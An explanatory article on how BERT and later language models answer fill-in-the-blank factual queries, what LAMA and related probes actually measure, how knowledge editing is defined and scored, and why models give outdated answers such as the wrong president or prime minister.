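# Wrong and outdated facts in language models such as BERT, and how they can be edited

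## How BERT is asked for a fact, and what it means to edit one

BERT, released by Google in October 2018, is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. BERT does this for words hidden from it. Given "The president of the United States is ___", it produces a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the user can take the most likely one as the answer. That answer depends on the text used to train BERT. It can be wrong if the text was wrong or if the president has changed since, and the trained model cannot update itself. Knowledge editing is the attempt to change a model's answer about a chosen fact without retraining the model from scratch.

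### How the blank gets filled

A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are whole words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. In an example from *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". The vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens (30,522 in the standard configuration, according to Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation). A special mask token marks the blank. Each mask is filled with one token, so a single mask can produce a surname that is in the vocabulary as a whole word, but not "Joe Biden", which is more than one token.

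BERT stores everything it learned from its training text in its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. BERT-base has 110 million of these and BERT-large has 340 million. The weights start at random values, and training shifts them a little at a time.

The main training task is the same fill-in-the-blank exercise. For each stretch of text, the training program picks 15% of the token positions at random. It puts the mask token at 80% of those positions and a random token at 10%, and leaves the last 10% alone. In "my dog is hairy", for instance, "hairy" usually becomes a mask, occasionally turns into "apple", and occasionally stays put. Devlin and colleagues mixed the treatments because masks don't appear in the text BERT handles when people later adapt it to other tasks. The mixture also means that no position is safe to ignore, since any token might be one that BERT has to predict.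 In all three cases the target is the original token, and the score is the log probability that BERT gave it. Training reduces the loss, which for an original token w is

loss = −log p(w | the surrounding text)

A probability of 0.5 for the right token costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. (BERT also trained on a second task, predicting whether one passage follows another, which matters little for facts.)

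If the training text contains "Barack Obama is the president of the United States" and "Obama" is hidden, training makes "Obama" more probable in that context. It would do the same for any other name that appeared there, because the loss compares the prediction only with the text.

BERT's training text came from English Wikipedia (about 2.5 billion words) and BookCorpus, a collection of books (about 800 million words). BERT went through all of it roughly 40 times. Devlin and colleagues removed Wikipedia's lists, tables and headers, so whatever BERT learned about presidents came from sentences that mention them rather than from a table of officeholders.

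Between the tokens and the answer lies a stack of transformer blocks, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the design for machine translation. Each token enters as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base, and each block revises all the vectors in two steps. The first is self-attention, which moves information between positions. From every vector the block computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions, and uses the matches to take a weighted sum of the values:

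Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax is a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers adding up to 1. This is how information from "president" and "United States" can reach the blank. Next comes the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

BERT replaces the max with a smoother function but keeps the same structure. In BERT-base, the matrix W₁ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, and W₂ brings them back to 768. These two matrices hold about 4.7 million weights per block, or 57 million over the 12 blocks, roughly half the model. The block adds each step's output to its input, so the step changes the vector instead of replacing it.

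After the last block, the network converts the vector at the blank into one score z for each vocabulary entry, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_v), summed over every entry v

The probabilities must add up to 1, so making "Biden" more likely at this blank makes something else less likely. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) gives some real outputs of BERT-large. For "Adolphe Adam died in ___", BERT-large gave "Paris", the correct answer, a log probability of −0.5, or about 61%, and "London" −3.5, or about 3%.

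### Models that predict the next word

Most language models in use today, including the GPT and Llama families, train on a different task. They predict each token from the ones before it, so the probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_N | w₁, …, w_{N−1})

Next-word models have blocks much like BERT's, except that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The network sets the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those positions a weight of zero. This makes little difference for the president query, since the blank comes last. But in "___ is the president of the United States", BERT can use the whole sentence to fill the blank, while a next-word model has no earlier words to use. A query for a next-word model therefore has to put the answer at the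 end.

Research on editing began with BERT and then largely moved away from it. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, worked on BERT itself, and De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, edited a BERT model adapted to fact-checking. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, observed that earlier studies had typically used models with fewer than a billion weights, and chose text-generating models with 3 and 6 billion for their own comparison. *KLOD* (2026), a recent editing method, uses next-word models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The ideas carry over because the blocks are so similar, but a success rate measured on one kind of model is weak evidence about the other. Yao and colleagues found that several methods with acceptable results on small models did poorly on their larger ones.

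### What it means for a model to know a fact

To test facts in bulk, researchers write each one as a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (United States, president, Joe Biden) or (Dante, born-in, Florence). A template then turns the triple into a cloze query, a fill-in-the-blank sentence with the object missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". Petroni and colleagues proposed a working definition in which a model knows a fact if it can predict the missing object in a cloze query that expresses the fact. In the strictest version, which most of their results use, the right object has to rank first among all the candidates. By that test, BERT-large got about a third of a large sample of Wikidata facts right.

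This definition of knowing a fact is deliberately minimal, and it can be too strict. When asked where the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, BERT-large gave Rome and Florence almost the same probability, about 17% each, with Rome just ahead. The correct answer is Florence, so the fact counts as unknown. The definition can also be too lenient, because, as Petroni and colleagues warn, a model may answer correctly just because certain names often occur together in its training text, without anything we would call understanding. "Knowing" a fact here describes the model's output for a particular sentence, so "editing" a fact means changing that output.

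A database might store the same triple in a table of countries, in the cell for the president of the United States. Overwriting that cell corrects every later lookup and leaves the other cells unchanged. The weights of a language model have no such cell. Zhu and colleagues and De Cao and colleagues both assume, without trying to prove it, that each fact is spread over many weights and that each weight affects many facts. De Cao and colleagues found, however, that the changes their method learned to make were concentrated in a small part of the network, so the spread need not be even. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) rates maintaining facts as easy in a knowledge base but difficult, with unpredictable side effects, in a language model.

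### The editing task

*MQuAKE* (2023), a test set for editing methods, defines an edit as a pair of triples with the same subject and relation but different objects, which one can write as (s, r, o → o′). The standard illustration in Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, is the president of the United States, changed from Trump to Biden. (That correction has itself gone out of date, since Trump returned to office in January 2025.)

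Zhu and colleagues stated the task for a whole collection of facts. Let F be the facts a model holds, S the ones to change and M their replacements. The edited model should hold

F′ = (F \ S) ∪ M

that is, everything in F except S, plus M. Their example is the marathon world record. When someone beats Eliud Kipchoge's time, the name at the blank should change and nearly everything else should stay.

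One could, in principle, correct the training text and train again, but someone would have to find every passage that states or implies the old fact, and training is expensive. Zhu and colleagues add that a retrained model should get the changed facts right only about as often as it gets other facts right, which for BERT is not very often. Someone editing a particular fact usually wants the model to get it right much more reliably than that.

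The harder half of the task is leaving the rest alone, because nobody can list everything a model holds. De Cao and colleagues approximate "all other predictions" with a finite sample of other queries. Yao and colleagues put the requirement in terms of scope. If f is the original model, f′ the edited one, and the edit asks for answer y to query x, then for any query q

f′(q) = y if q is in scope, and f′(q) = f(q) if q is out of scope

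The scope contains x and its rewordings, and unrelated queries fall outside it.

### Reliability, generality and locality

Almost every editing study reports three measures that follow from this. For example, an edit might use the query "The president of the United States is ___" to change the answer from Trump to Biden.

Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the query used for the edit. In this example, the edit passes if the model's top-ranked token for that exact sentence is "Biden". Researchers make many edits and report the share that pass.

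Generality is how often the model gives the new answer when the query is reworded, for instance as "The name of America's president is ___". An edited model can pass on reliability but fail on generality if the edit has tied the new name to one wording. The test is harder when the rewordings differ more from the original query. Yao and colleagues point out that several studies produced their rewordings by machine-translating a sentence into another language and back, which often changes only a word or two.

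Locality is how far answers about unrelated facts stay the same after an edit. "The president of France is ___" should get the same answer as before. The definition in *HoReN* (2026), another recent editing method, makes explicit that answers are compared with the model's own earlier output, not with the truth. Keeping an outdated name for the French president therefore counts as a success, and an edit that happened to correct the name would lose points. De Cao and colleagues give a sensible reason for this. People may already have analysed and tested a deployed model's predictions, and they need to know that those predictions still hold.

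Studies also differ in how small a change they can detect. Yao and colleagues check whether the answer changed. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) instead measures the distance between the full probability distributions before and after the edit, which can detect damage too small to change the top answer. Its example of an unrelated query is which team Messi plays for. An edit is probably less likely to disturb that answer than the answer to who is president of France, a question that shares most of its words with the edited sentence.

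None of the three measures means much alone. A method that changes nothing has perfect locality. Yao and colleagues compared methods on the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J, using a set of deliberately false edits called CounterFact. De Cao and colleagues' method left 94% of unrelated answers unchanged but made only 13% of the edits. Further training of selected layers scored 99.9% on reliability and 97.5% on generality but left only 1% of unrelated answers unchanged. A plain average of those last three figures is 66%, even though almost all the unrelated answers changed. *HoReN* combines the measures with a geometric mean, the cube root of their product, which would give the same model about 21%.

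The names of the measures vary somewhat. Many papers use "generalization" for generality, and some use "specificity" for locality. De Cao and colleagues, who wrote before the usage settled, define two of the words differently. Their "reliability" covers both making the change and leaving other facts unchanged, and their "generality" is the ability to edit a model that has not been prepared for editing.

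These measures also cover only rewordings of the edited fact and unrelated facts, so they miss related facts that should change with it. For example, if the president changes from Trump to Biden, the answer to "The first lady of the United States is ___" should change as well.

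## How many facts BERT gets right, and what the tests measure

BERT-large scored about a third on the Wikidata facts in LAMA (Language Model Analysis), a test that Petroni and colleagues published in 2019. Later researchers have mostly accepted the score but argued about its cause. If BERT predicts Rome as someone's birthplace only because the surname sounds Italian, it has stored no specific fact about that person for an edit to correct.

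### The LAMA test

LAMA takes its facts from four sources. Google-RE supplies birthplaces, birth dates and places of death from Wikipedia. T-REx, the largest source, supplies Wikidata triples for 41 relations, such as capital, employer and native language, with up to 1,000 for each. ConceptNet adds common-sense facts, such as "Ravens can fly". SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, adds 305 questions that Petroni and colleagues rewrote as statements with a blank. For example, "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

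For Google-RE and T-REx, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation by hand. They kept only facts whose object is a single token, because producing several tokens requires choosing how to search for the best sequence, and that choice would affect the score. They also compared BERT with models that had different vocabularies. A larger vocabulary contains more wrong answers that could outrank the right one, so they limited every model to the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies shared.

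The main score is precision at one, the share of queries for which the model ranks the correct object first. Petroni and colleagues computed it for each relation and then averaged over relations. They compared BERT with a baseline that always guesses the most common object for the relation. This baseline is hard to beat because its counts come from the test data, which BERT had no access to.

| Source | Queries | Commonest object (%) | BERT-large (%) |
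|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| T-REx, all | 34,039 | 22.0 | 32.3 |
| T-REx, one-to-one relations | 937 | 1.8 | 74.5 |
| T-REx, many-to-one relations | 20,006 | 23.9 | 34.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many relations | 13,096 | 22.0 | 24.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | 17.4 |

The 74.5% for the one-to-one group comes from only two relations, "capital" and its inverse "capital of". On many-to-many relations, such as which countries share a border, BERT-large scored about 2 points higher than the guesser. On birth dates it scored 1.4%, below the guesser's 1.9%.

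These were still good results for 2019. The best of the other language models reached 18.3% on T-REx. Petroni and colleagues also tested a program built to extract triples from text, giving it the sentences that state the facts and helping it match up the names. It scored only slightly higher than BERT-large on T-REx, at 33.8%, and lower on Google-RE, at 7.6%.

BERT-large's wrong answers are usually of the right type. For "Dani Alves plays with ___", its first choices were "Santos", "Porto" and "Sporting", all football clubs. The listed answer was Barcelona, which Alves had left by then. For the developer of JDK, a programming toolkit, it gave IBM, Intel and Microsoft instead of Oracle. Some correct answers were marked wrong because they didn't match the answer key. BERT-large called the English bulldog a subclass of "dogs" when the key had "dog", and said that Kenya maintains diplomatic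 relations with India when the key had Uganda. On T-REx, the right object was among the top ten answers about 60% of the time and among the top hundred about 80%.

Accuracy rose with how often the object appeared in BERT's training text, but not with how often the subject appeared. This fits better with BERT learning which clubs are common answers than with it learning about Alves from sentences about Alves. In the second case, more sentences about Alves should improve accuracy. The evidence is only a correlation, but later experiments tested the idea directly.

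### Guessing from the name

BERT-base correctly predicts that the native language of the French actor Jean Marais is French, but it wrongly predicts Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and English for Annick Alane, who were also French actors. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, suspected that BERT often inferred the answer from the name, and built a harder version of LAMA called LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names").

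Two filters remove queries from Google-RE and T-REx that BERT could answer from the subject's name. The first removes any query whose answer is part of the name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". It removed 12% of all queries and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second removes queries whose answer BERT associates with a person's first or last name. For a query about Jean Marais whose answer is "French", it gives BERT "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", then the same sentence with "Marais". If "French" is among the top three answers for either name, the query is removed. With both filters applied, BERT-base's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 20.2% and BERT-large's from 30.6% to 23.0%.

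Removing easy questions lowers the score on any test, so the drop alone proves little. Stronger evidence comes from a variant of BERT-base in which Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with a vector for that person or thing, learned from Wikipedia. This variant could not use the spelling of the names. It scored 29.1% on the full set and 28.2% on LAMA-UHN, so the removed queries were hardly easier for it than the rest.

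BERT-base scored 21.8% on the T-REx part of LAMA-UHN with LAMA's own templates, according to Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. Always guessing the most common object scored 23.8%. BERT's overall score on these queries is therefore no evidence that it holds many facts. It may still hold some, because the facts it gets right could differ from those that guessing gets right.

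### Guessing from the template

The guesser does so well because some answers in LAMA are far more common than others. French is the answer to 60% of the questions about native language, and Antarctica is the answer to 72% of those about continents. To remove this skew, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built WIKI-UNI, a test set with the same 41 relations but with every object of a relation appearing equally often. BERT-large's precision fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

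BERT's answers barely changed between the two datasets. On LAMA, BERT-large's five most frequent answers for a relation made up 58% of its predictions on average. On WIKI-UNI they still made up 52%, although the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the queries. Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well, leaving "___ was born in ___", and had BERT predict the last blank. In more than half of the relations, these predictions had a correlation above 0.6 with the ones BERT made with the subject included. They concluded that BERT's predictions depend mostly on the template, with a moderate influence from the subject.

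That conclusion seems right in direction but a little overstated. The best constant guess on WIKI-UNI would score about 1.7%, and BERT-large scored nearly ten times that, so its answers depend a good deal on the subject. Some of this advantage will come from names that hint at the answer, which LAMA's construction rules do not screen out. A balanced set also contains more rare objects, which BERT was already worse at predicting, so part of the drop may reflect facts it never learned well rather than the loss of lucky guesses.

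### Negated queries and stray words

*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) includes a test that adds "not" to the queries. BERT-large's top answer to both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" was "fly", with probabilities of about 61% and 74%. Negation left the top answer unchanged for 45% of queries on T-REx's many-to-one relations and 54% on its many-to-many relations. In other cases the answer changed appropriately, as when BERT-large completed "Lexus is owned by ___" with "Toyota" and "Lexus is not owned by ___" with "Ferrari".

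This result reflects BERT's grasp of "not" more than its knowledge of facts. A model could hold the fact that birds fly and still mishandle a negated sentence. Kassner and Schütze suspect this happens because negated sentences are rarer in ordinary text. BERT also cannot decline to answer. When Kassner and Schütze trained BERT further to label sentences from an artificial language as true or false, it handled unseen negated sentences perfectly.

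Their second experiment, which bears more directly on facts, took only queries that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a single wrong word in front of each. For "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___", BERT gave the right answer, Moscow, a probability of about 30% and Kiev about 20%. With "Kiev?" in front, Kiev rose to nearly 100% and Moscow fell to 0.2%. When the added word was one of BERT's highly ranked wrong answers, precision dropped from 100% to about 40% on many-to-one relations and almost to zero on birthplaces. A randomly chosen word, such as "Dinosaurs?", lowered precision on the many-to-one relations by only 22 points. Putting twenty neutral sentences between the added word and the query reduced the drop on those relations but not on birthplaces.

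So even a correct answer may score only slightly higher than the alternatives. Placing a helpful passage before the query can also change the answer, which makes this sensitivity useful in practice.

### The same fact in different words

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tests whether BERT can recall a fact it knows however the question is worded. Its dataset, ParaRel, contains 328 wordings for 38 relations, about nine per relation. The task is easier than LAMA's because the model chooses only among objects that occur with the relation, so a birthplace query can return only places.

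Under these conditions, BERT-large got 48.1% of facts right with LAMA's original wording. But two wordings of the same query produced the same answer only 61.1% of the time, and BERT-large was right on every wording for only 29.5% of facts. For the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, it correctly answered Amsterdam when the query used "was born in", but answered Madagascar when it used "is native to". Its answer for the maker of a Nissan car changed to Renault when "is produced by" was replaced with "is created by".

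Petroni and colleagues had earlier found that BERT's predictions were fairly consistent across different sentences about the same fact. But those sentences came from Wikipedia, and BERT had probably been trained on many of them.

Some of the inconsistency seems to come from how BERT handles different wordings rather than from missing facts. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base further to give matching answers across the wordings of three relations, then tested it on 25 others. On those 25, the share of facts it got right on every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%.

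ParaRel also gives a baseline for judging how well an edit generalizes. If BERT gives the new fact for the original query but not for several rewordings, the edited fact is about as consistent as many facts BERT learned in training. Someone making an edit will usually want better than that, but such failures aren't always specific to editing.

### Is the score a lower bound?

The main defence of LAMA is that it underestimates BERT. Petroni and colleagues argued that a single hand-written template gives a lower bound on the facts that can be retrieved from a model, since another template might have produced the right answer. They compared this to a conventional knowledge base, which returns nothing if the user gets the name of the relation wrong.

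Some of the templates were poor. The one for citizenship, "x is y citizen", scored zero in Cao and colleagues' test. Its answer key has country names like "Japan", but the sentence needs "Japanese". In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) looked for better wordings by mining Wikipedia sentences and by translating templates into German and back. "DirectX is developed by ___" had produced "Intel", while "___ released the DirectX" produced the correct answer, "Microsoft". Choosing the best single wording for each relation raised BERT-large's accuracy on T-REx from 32.3% to 39.4%. Combining many wordings raised BERT-base's from 31.1% to 39.6%.

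Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, put ten solved examples with similar subjects before the query, and BERT-large reached 44.8% on T-REx. Without an example, BERT's first guess for "Rodmarton is a ___" was "farmer", but after "Nantmor is a village" it answered "village" with a probability of 75.5%. Zhong and colleagues replaced the words of the template with adjustable vectors and tuned them on about 800 facts per relation. BERT-base then reached 48.6%.

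Zhong and colleagues found that a right answer doesn't always reflect a stored fact, so these gains don't necessarily raise the lower bound on how many facts BERT stores. A simple classifier that counts words in the subject's name, with no language model, got 24.6% of LAMA right after training only on the facts used to tune the prompts. It learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. Tuned prompts can exploit the same patterns, and they drew some correct answers even from a BERT with random weights, which stores no facts.

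Cao and colleagues found a similar problem with the mined wordings. For the relation "work location", the sentence "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3%. The second sentence is about birthplace, but the places BERT ranks highest for it happen to match those in the answer key. Cao and colleagues also found that solved examples mainly help BERT give the right type of answer. Among candidates of that type, the correct one moved up in 33% of cases, moved down in 31% and otherwise stayed where it was. On Google-RE, where "was born in" already makes the type clear, Adolphs and colleagues' examples lowered BERT-large's score from 10.5% to 7.0%.

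The reply is therefore right about individual facts but not about the total. BERT does hold some facts that LAMA's templates miss, as the DirectX case suggests. Zhong and colleagues' tuned prompts also beat earlier ones on the queries that their random controls could not answer, so part of the gain is probably real recall. But LAMA also counts correct guesses as knowledge, so its total can be too high or too low and is not a bound on what BERT knows.

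On ParaRel, which words each fact in several ways, BERT-large was right on at least one wording for 65.7% of facts and on every wording for 29.5%. The gap gives some idea of the uncertainty in how many facts it knows. Neither figure measures knowledge alone. BERT-large could easily get one of nine attempts right by luck when choosing from a short list of candidates, and a model that always named the most common object would be right on every wording for 23.1% of facts.

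*BERT-kNN* (2020) reached a harsher verdict, that BERT's knowledge is "mainly based on guessing". Its evidence was that adding a Wikipedia search to BERT-base raised the LAMA score by about 10 points, even though BERT had already trained on Wikipedia. The gain shows that BERT fails to recall much of what it read, but not that its correct answers were guesses.

### Stored but not recalled

Recent work on much larger models has made the old lower-bound argument measurable by separating whether a model stores a fact from whether it can produce it when asked. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied three next-word models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, then compared two ways of ranking right answers above wrong ones. One used the model's output probabilities, and the other used a simple classifier trained to recognise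 correct answers from the model's internal vectors. The classifier's ranking was better by 40% on average. For 9% of questions, it put the right answer first even though the model had not produced that answer in any of the 1,000 samples.

Zhong and colleagues' warning applies here too. The classifier learned from other facts of the same relations, so some of the hidden knowledge may come from the classifier. One of the four relations was "manufacturer", which Zhong and colleagues' word-counting classifier had predicted 62% of the time on LAMA.

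Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, avoided a trained classifier altogether. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, sampling eight answers to each question. If g(q) is the share of gradable answers to question q that are correct, then a model

encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E

knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q

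E contains two prompts that reproduce the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing object. Q contains four ordinary questions without the passage, two asking for the object and two asking for the subject.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% when they had to answer immediately. Letting the models reason before answering cut the failures to 11 or 12%. The definitions make some gap between encoding and recall likely, because a model has to pass only one prompt for a fact to count as encoded, but must answer all four questions correctly for it to count as known. But reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded, as one would expect if the encoding test detects facts the models have stored.

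Gemini-3-Pro encoded almost as large a share of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages as from the most visited (94.5% versus 99.5%), but it could directly recall a much smaller share of the encoded facts (63.3% versus 84.6%). Larger size mainly helped models encode facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, while failures to recall encoded facts became more common.

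Calderon and colleagues' results on wording differ from ParaRel's. They compared questions close to the Wikipedia text with natural rephrasings and found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests. These tests compared overall distributions of scores, so they could miss changes to individual facts if some answers went from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Wording did matter in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), which reworded only the wrong options in a multiple-choice science test. Accuracy fell by 12 to 13% for models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and frontier models were also sensitive to phrasing.

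So if a large recent model gets a fact like Alves's club wrong, that is weak evidence that the right answer is missing from its weights. This may not hold for the presidency, because Calderon and colleagues deliberately left out facts that change with time.

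## Why a model names the wrong president

Nobody seems to have published BERT's answer to "The president of the United States is ___". In *Trivial BERsuiT*, McCormick (2020) asked BERT-large a series of trivia questions, and the model correctly named Winston Churchill as the British prime minister from 1940 to 1945. None of McCormick's examples is about an American president.

The nearest recorded case also concerns British prime ministers. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Masked Language Models on Temporal Concept Drift* (Margatina et al., 2023) tested versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 model with BERT's architecture and a longer training run, on the query "The surname of the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is ___". In 2022, the standard base and large versions both gave the names of people who had held the office between 2010 and 2019. Versions trained further on tweets up to 2020, 2021 and 2022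 gave "Johnson", which the paper counted as correct. The version whose tweets stopped in 2019 gave "Boris", which is the right person but would be marked wrong because it is not a surname.

The standard models' answers could have been right when RoBERTa's training text was collected. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains no text, and a stale fact is one that was true when the training text was written but has since changed. Even the answer key in this example was going stale, because Boris Johnson left office on 6 September 2022, the month Margatina and colleagues give as their time of writing.

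An outdated answer can also become correct again. If a model from 2018 answers "Trump" to the president query, that answer was correct until January 2021 and wrong for the next four years. It has been correct again since January 2025, so a test today would count it as correct, although the model has no information about anything after 2018. Testing whether a model is up to date therefore requires facts whose current answer was never true before the model's training cutoff.

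The cutoff explains why a model misses later changes, but models also get earlier changes wrong, even when the new name was in their training text. BERT came out 21 months after Trump succeeded Obama, so its training text could easily have contained sentences calling each man the current president.

### Why the older name can win

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The president of the United States is ___" 1,000 times, with Obama in the blank 600 times and Trump 400 times. The sentences come from different years but have no dates.

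Let q(w) be the share of the sentences that have the name w, and p(w) the probability that the model gives to w. The loss on each sentence is −log p of the name that appears there, so the average loss is

L(p) = −Σ q(w) log p(w)

To find the p that makes this smallest, compare it with the loss when p equals q:

L(p) − L(q) = Σ q(w) log (q(w) / p(w))

The right-hand side is never negative. This follows from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, which gives

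Σ q(w) log (p(w) / q(w)) ≤ Σ q(w) (p(w) / q(w) − 1) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

The two sides are equal only when p(w) = q(w) for every name, so the loss is lowest when each name's probability equals its share of the text, here 60% for Obama and 40% for Trump.

At that point the average loss is 0.67. A model that gave Trump 90% and Obama 10% would have a loss of 1.42, so further training on the same text would move it back towards Obama. If the most likely word is taken as the answer, the answer is always "Obama", even though Trump is president. The formula does not take into account which sentences are newer.

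If every year in office produced the same number of sentences about a president, and the old ones stayed in the collection, a new president would have to serve as long as the predecessor to be mentioned as often, which after Obama would take eight years. The real delay is probably shorter. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, point out that collections of web text contain more new documents than old ones, partly because people update old pages. Wikipedia's editors also update old pages, so BERT's training text may have favoured Obama less than a news archive would.

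The derivation also treats the query as fixed. Real sentences contain clues such as "was" or "in 2012", which let a model tell the two presidents apart, and the model learns from similar sentences as well as identical ones. Training also stops before the loss reaches its minimum. We can therefore expect a real model to tend toward the 60:40 ratio, but not necessarily to match it exactly.

Explicit dates are rarer than one might think. In the news articles that Dhingra and colleagues used, only about 3.9% of sentences mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018. For the rest, a model without dates has to average over the years from which the sentence might come:

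p(w | query) = Σ p(t | query) · p(w | query, t), summed over every year t

If each training sentence is labeled with its year, the model can learn p(w | query, t) directly. In the invented example, if every Obama sentence dates from before 2017 and every Trump sentence from 2017 or later, a model given the year could reduce the loss from 0.67 to zero.

### Training with the year attached

Dhingra and colleagues tested this idea with TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries about facts that change. They took nine relations from Wikidata, including employer, political party, sports team and head of government, and wrote a separate query for each year from 2010 to 2020 in which a fact was true. The answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019.

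They used T5, a Google model that can fill a blank with several tokens. They trained a version with about 770 million weights in three ways on news articles from 2010 to 2018, a million from each year. They trained one model on the articles without dates and another with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each text. The third system was a set of nine models, one for each year. They also trained all of the models on a few TempLAMA queries about other subjects, to teach them the expected form of the answers.

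The scores below measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100. The first row is for a T5 model that had extra training on Wikipedia and the query format, but none on the news.

| Training | Queries for 2010–18 | Queries for 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| No news articles | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| News without dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine models, one per year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
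| News with the year attached | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The model without dates often named whoever was most prominent over the whole period its training text covered. It predicted Janet Yellen as chair of the Federal Reserve in 2019, although Jerome Powell had taken over in February 2018, within that period. It predicted Michael Bloomberg as mayor of New York City in 2016, although he had left office at the end of 2013. The year-tagged model named the right person in both cases.

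The averaging can also produce an answer that is too recent. On a question about who headed the British government in 2011, the undated model named Theresa May, who took office five years later. The comparison is a little unfair to this model, because only the year-tagged model was told which year the question was about. Without the year, the undated model has to give the same answer to the same words every time, and no single answer is right for every year.

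Given that advantage, a gain of 1.5 points on the years covered by the training text is small. Simply training on news articles gained more than 10 points. Even with the year attached, most answers were wrong or incomplete, so the mixing of years seems to be a cause of error on TempLAMA, but not the main one. Many of the queries are about the employers or teams of people who get far less coverage than a president.

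The undated model did better than the single-year models on long-lasting answers, and worse on answers that lasted less than five years. This is expected from the derivation, because a long-lasting answer takes up a larger share of the text. A single-year model did worse the further the query was from its own year, especially if the query was about a later year.

The benefit of the year prefix also depended on model size. Over all eleven years, it added 2.1 points for a model with 11 billion weights and 1.6 for the one with 770 million. The smallest model, which has 110 million weights (about as many as BERT-base), lost 0.2 points. Keeping a separate answer for each year means storing more facts, and a small model may not have room for them.

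A date prefix cannot supply facts from after the cutoff. None of the models predicted the TempLAMA answers that changed in 2019 or 2020. Dhingra and colleagues attribute the year-tagged model's higher score for those years to facts that had stayed the same. The prefix can, however, make the model less confident in facts that are likely to expire. When the researchers moved the year in the prefix forward from 2019 to 2029, the model's confidence in its 2018 answers fell faster for facts that had changed before than for facts that had not.

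They also wrote 86 queries about future locations. Some have answers that should change every year, such as the host city of the Super Bowl, and others have answers that should almost never change, such as the location of the Space Needle. The T5 model without news training was about equally confident in all cases. Both news-trained models became less certain for later years, especially about events that move often. These results are at most suggestive, because the queries were few and all hand-picked.

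Rosin, Guy and Radinsky (2021), in *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models*, applied a similar method to BERT-base itself. They put a token for the year in front of each text and sometimes hid that token, so that BERT also learned to predict when a text was written. One illustration of the training format pairs a token for 2021 with the sentence "Joe Biden is the President of the United States". They tested the method on changes in the meanings of words and on dating sentences, so their results don't show whether it makes BERT better at naming officeholders.

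### What newer text changes

The tweet-trained models in the prime minister example come from TimeLMs, a public series by Loureiro and colleagues. Every model starts from RoBERTa-base. The first was trained on tweets up to December 2019, and a new one followed for each quarter until mid-2022, making 11 in all. Each later model was trained on the new quarter's tweets together with those from earlier quarters, so its training data still contained the old names.

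To test the series, Margatina and colleagues built DynamicTempLAMA, which extends TempLAMA to 16 relations, covers 2019 to 2022 and divides the facts by quarter. It sorts each quarter's facts into those that changed, stayed the same, appeared for the first time or disappeared from Wikidata. A quarter has about 8,500 queries on average, but only about 450 have a single-token answer. LAMA's usual method therefore discards 95% of the queries, including nearly all whose answer is a full name.

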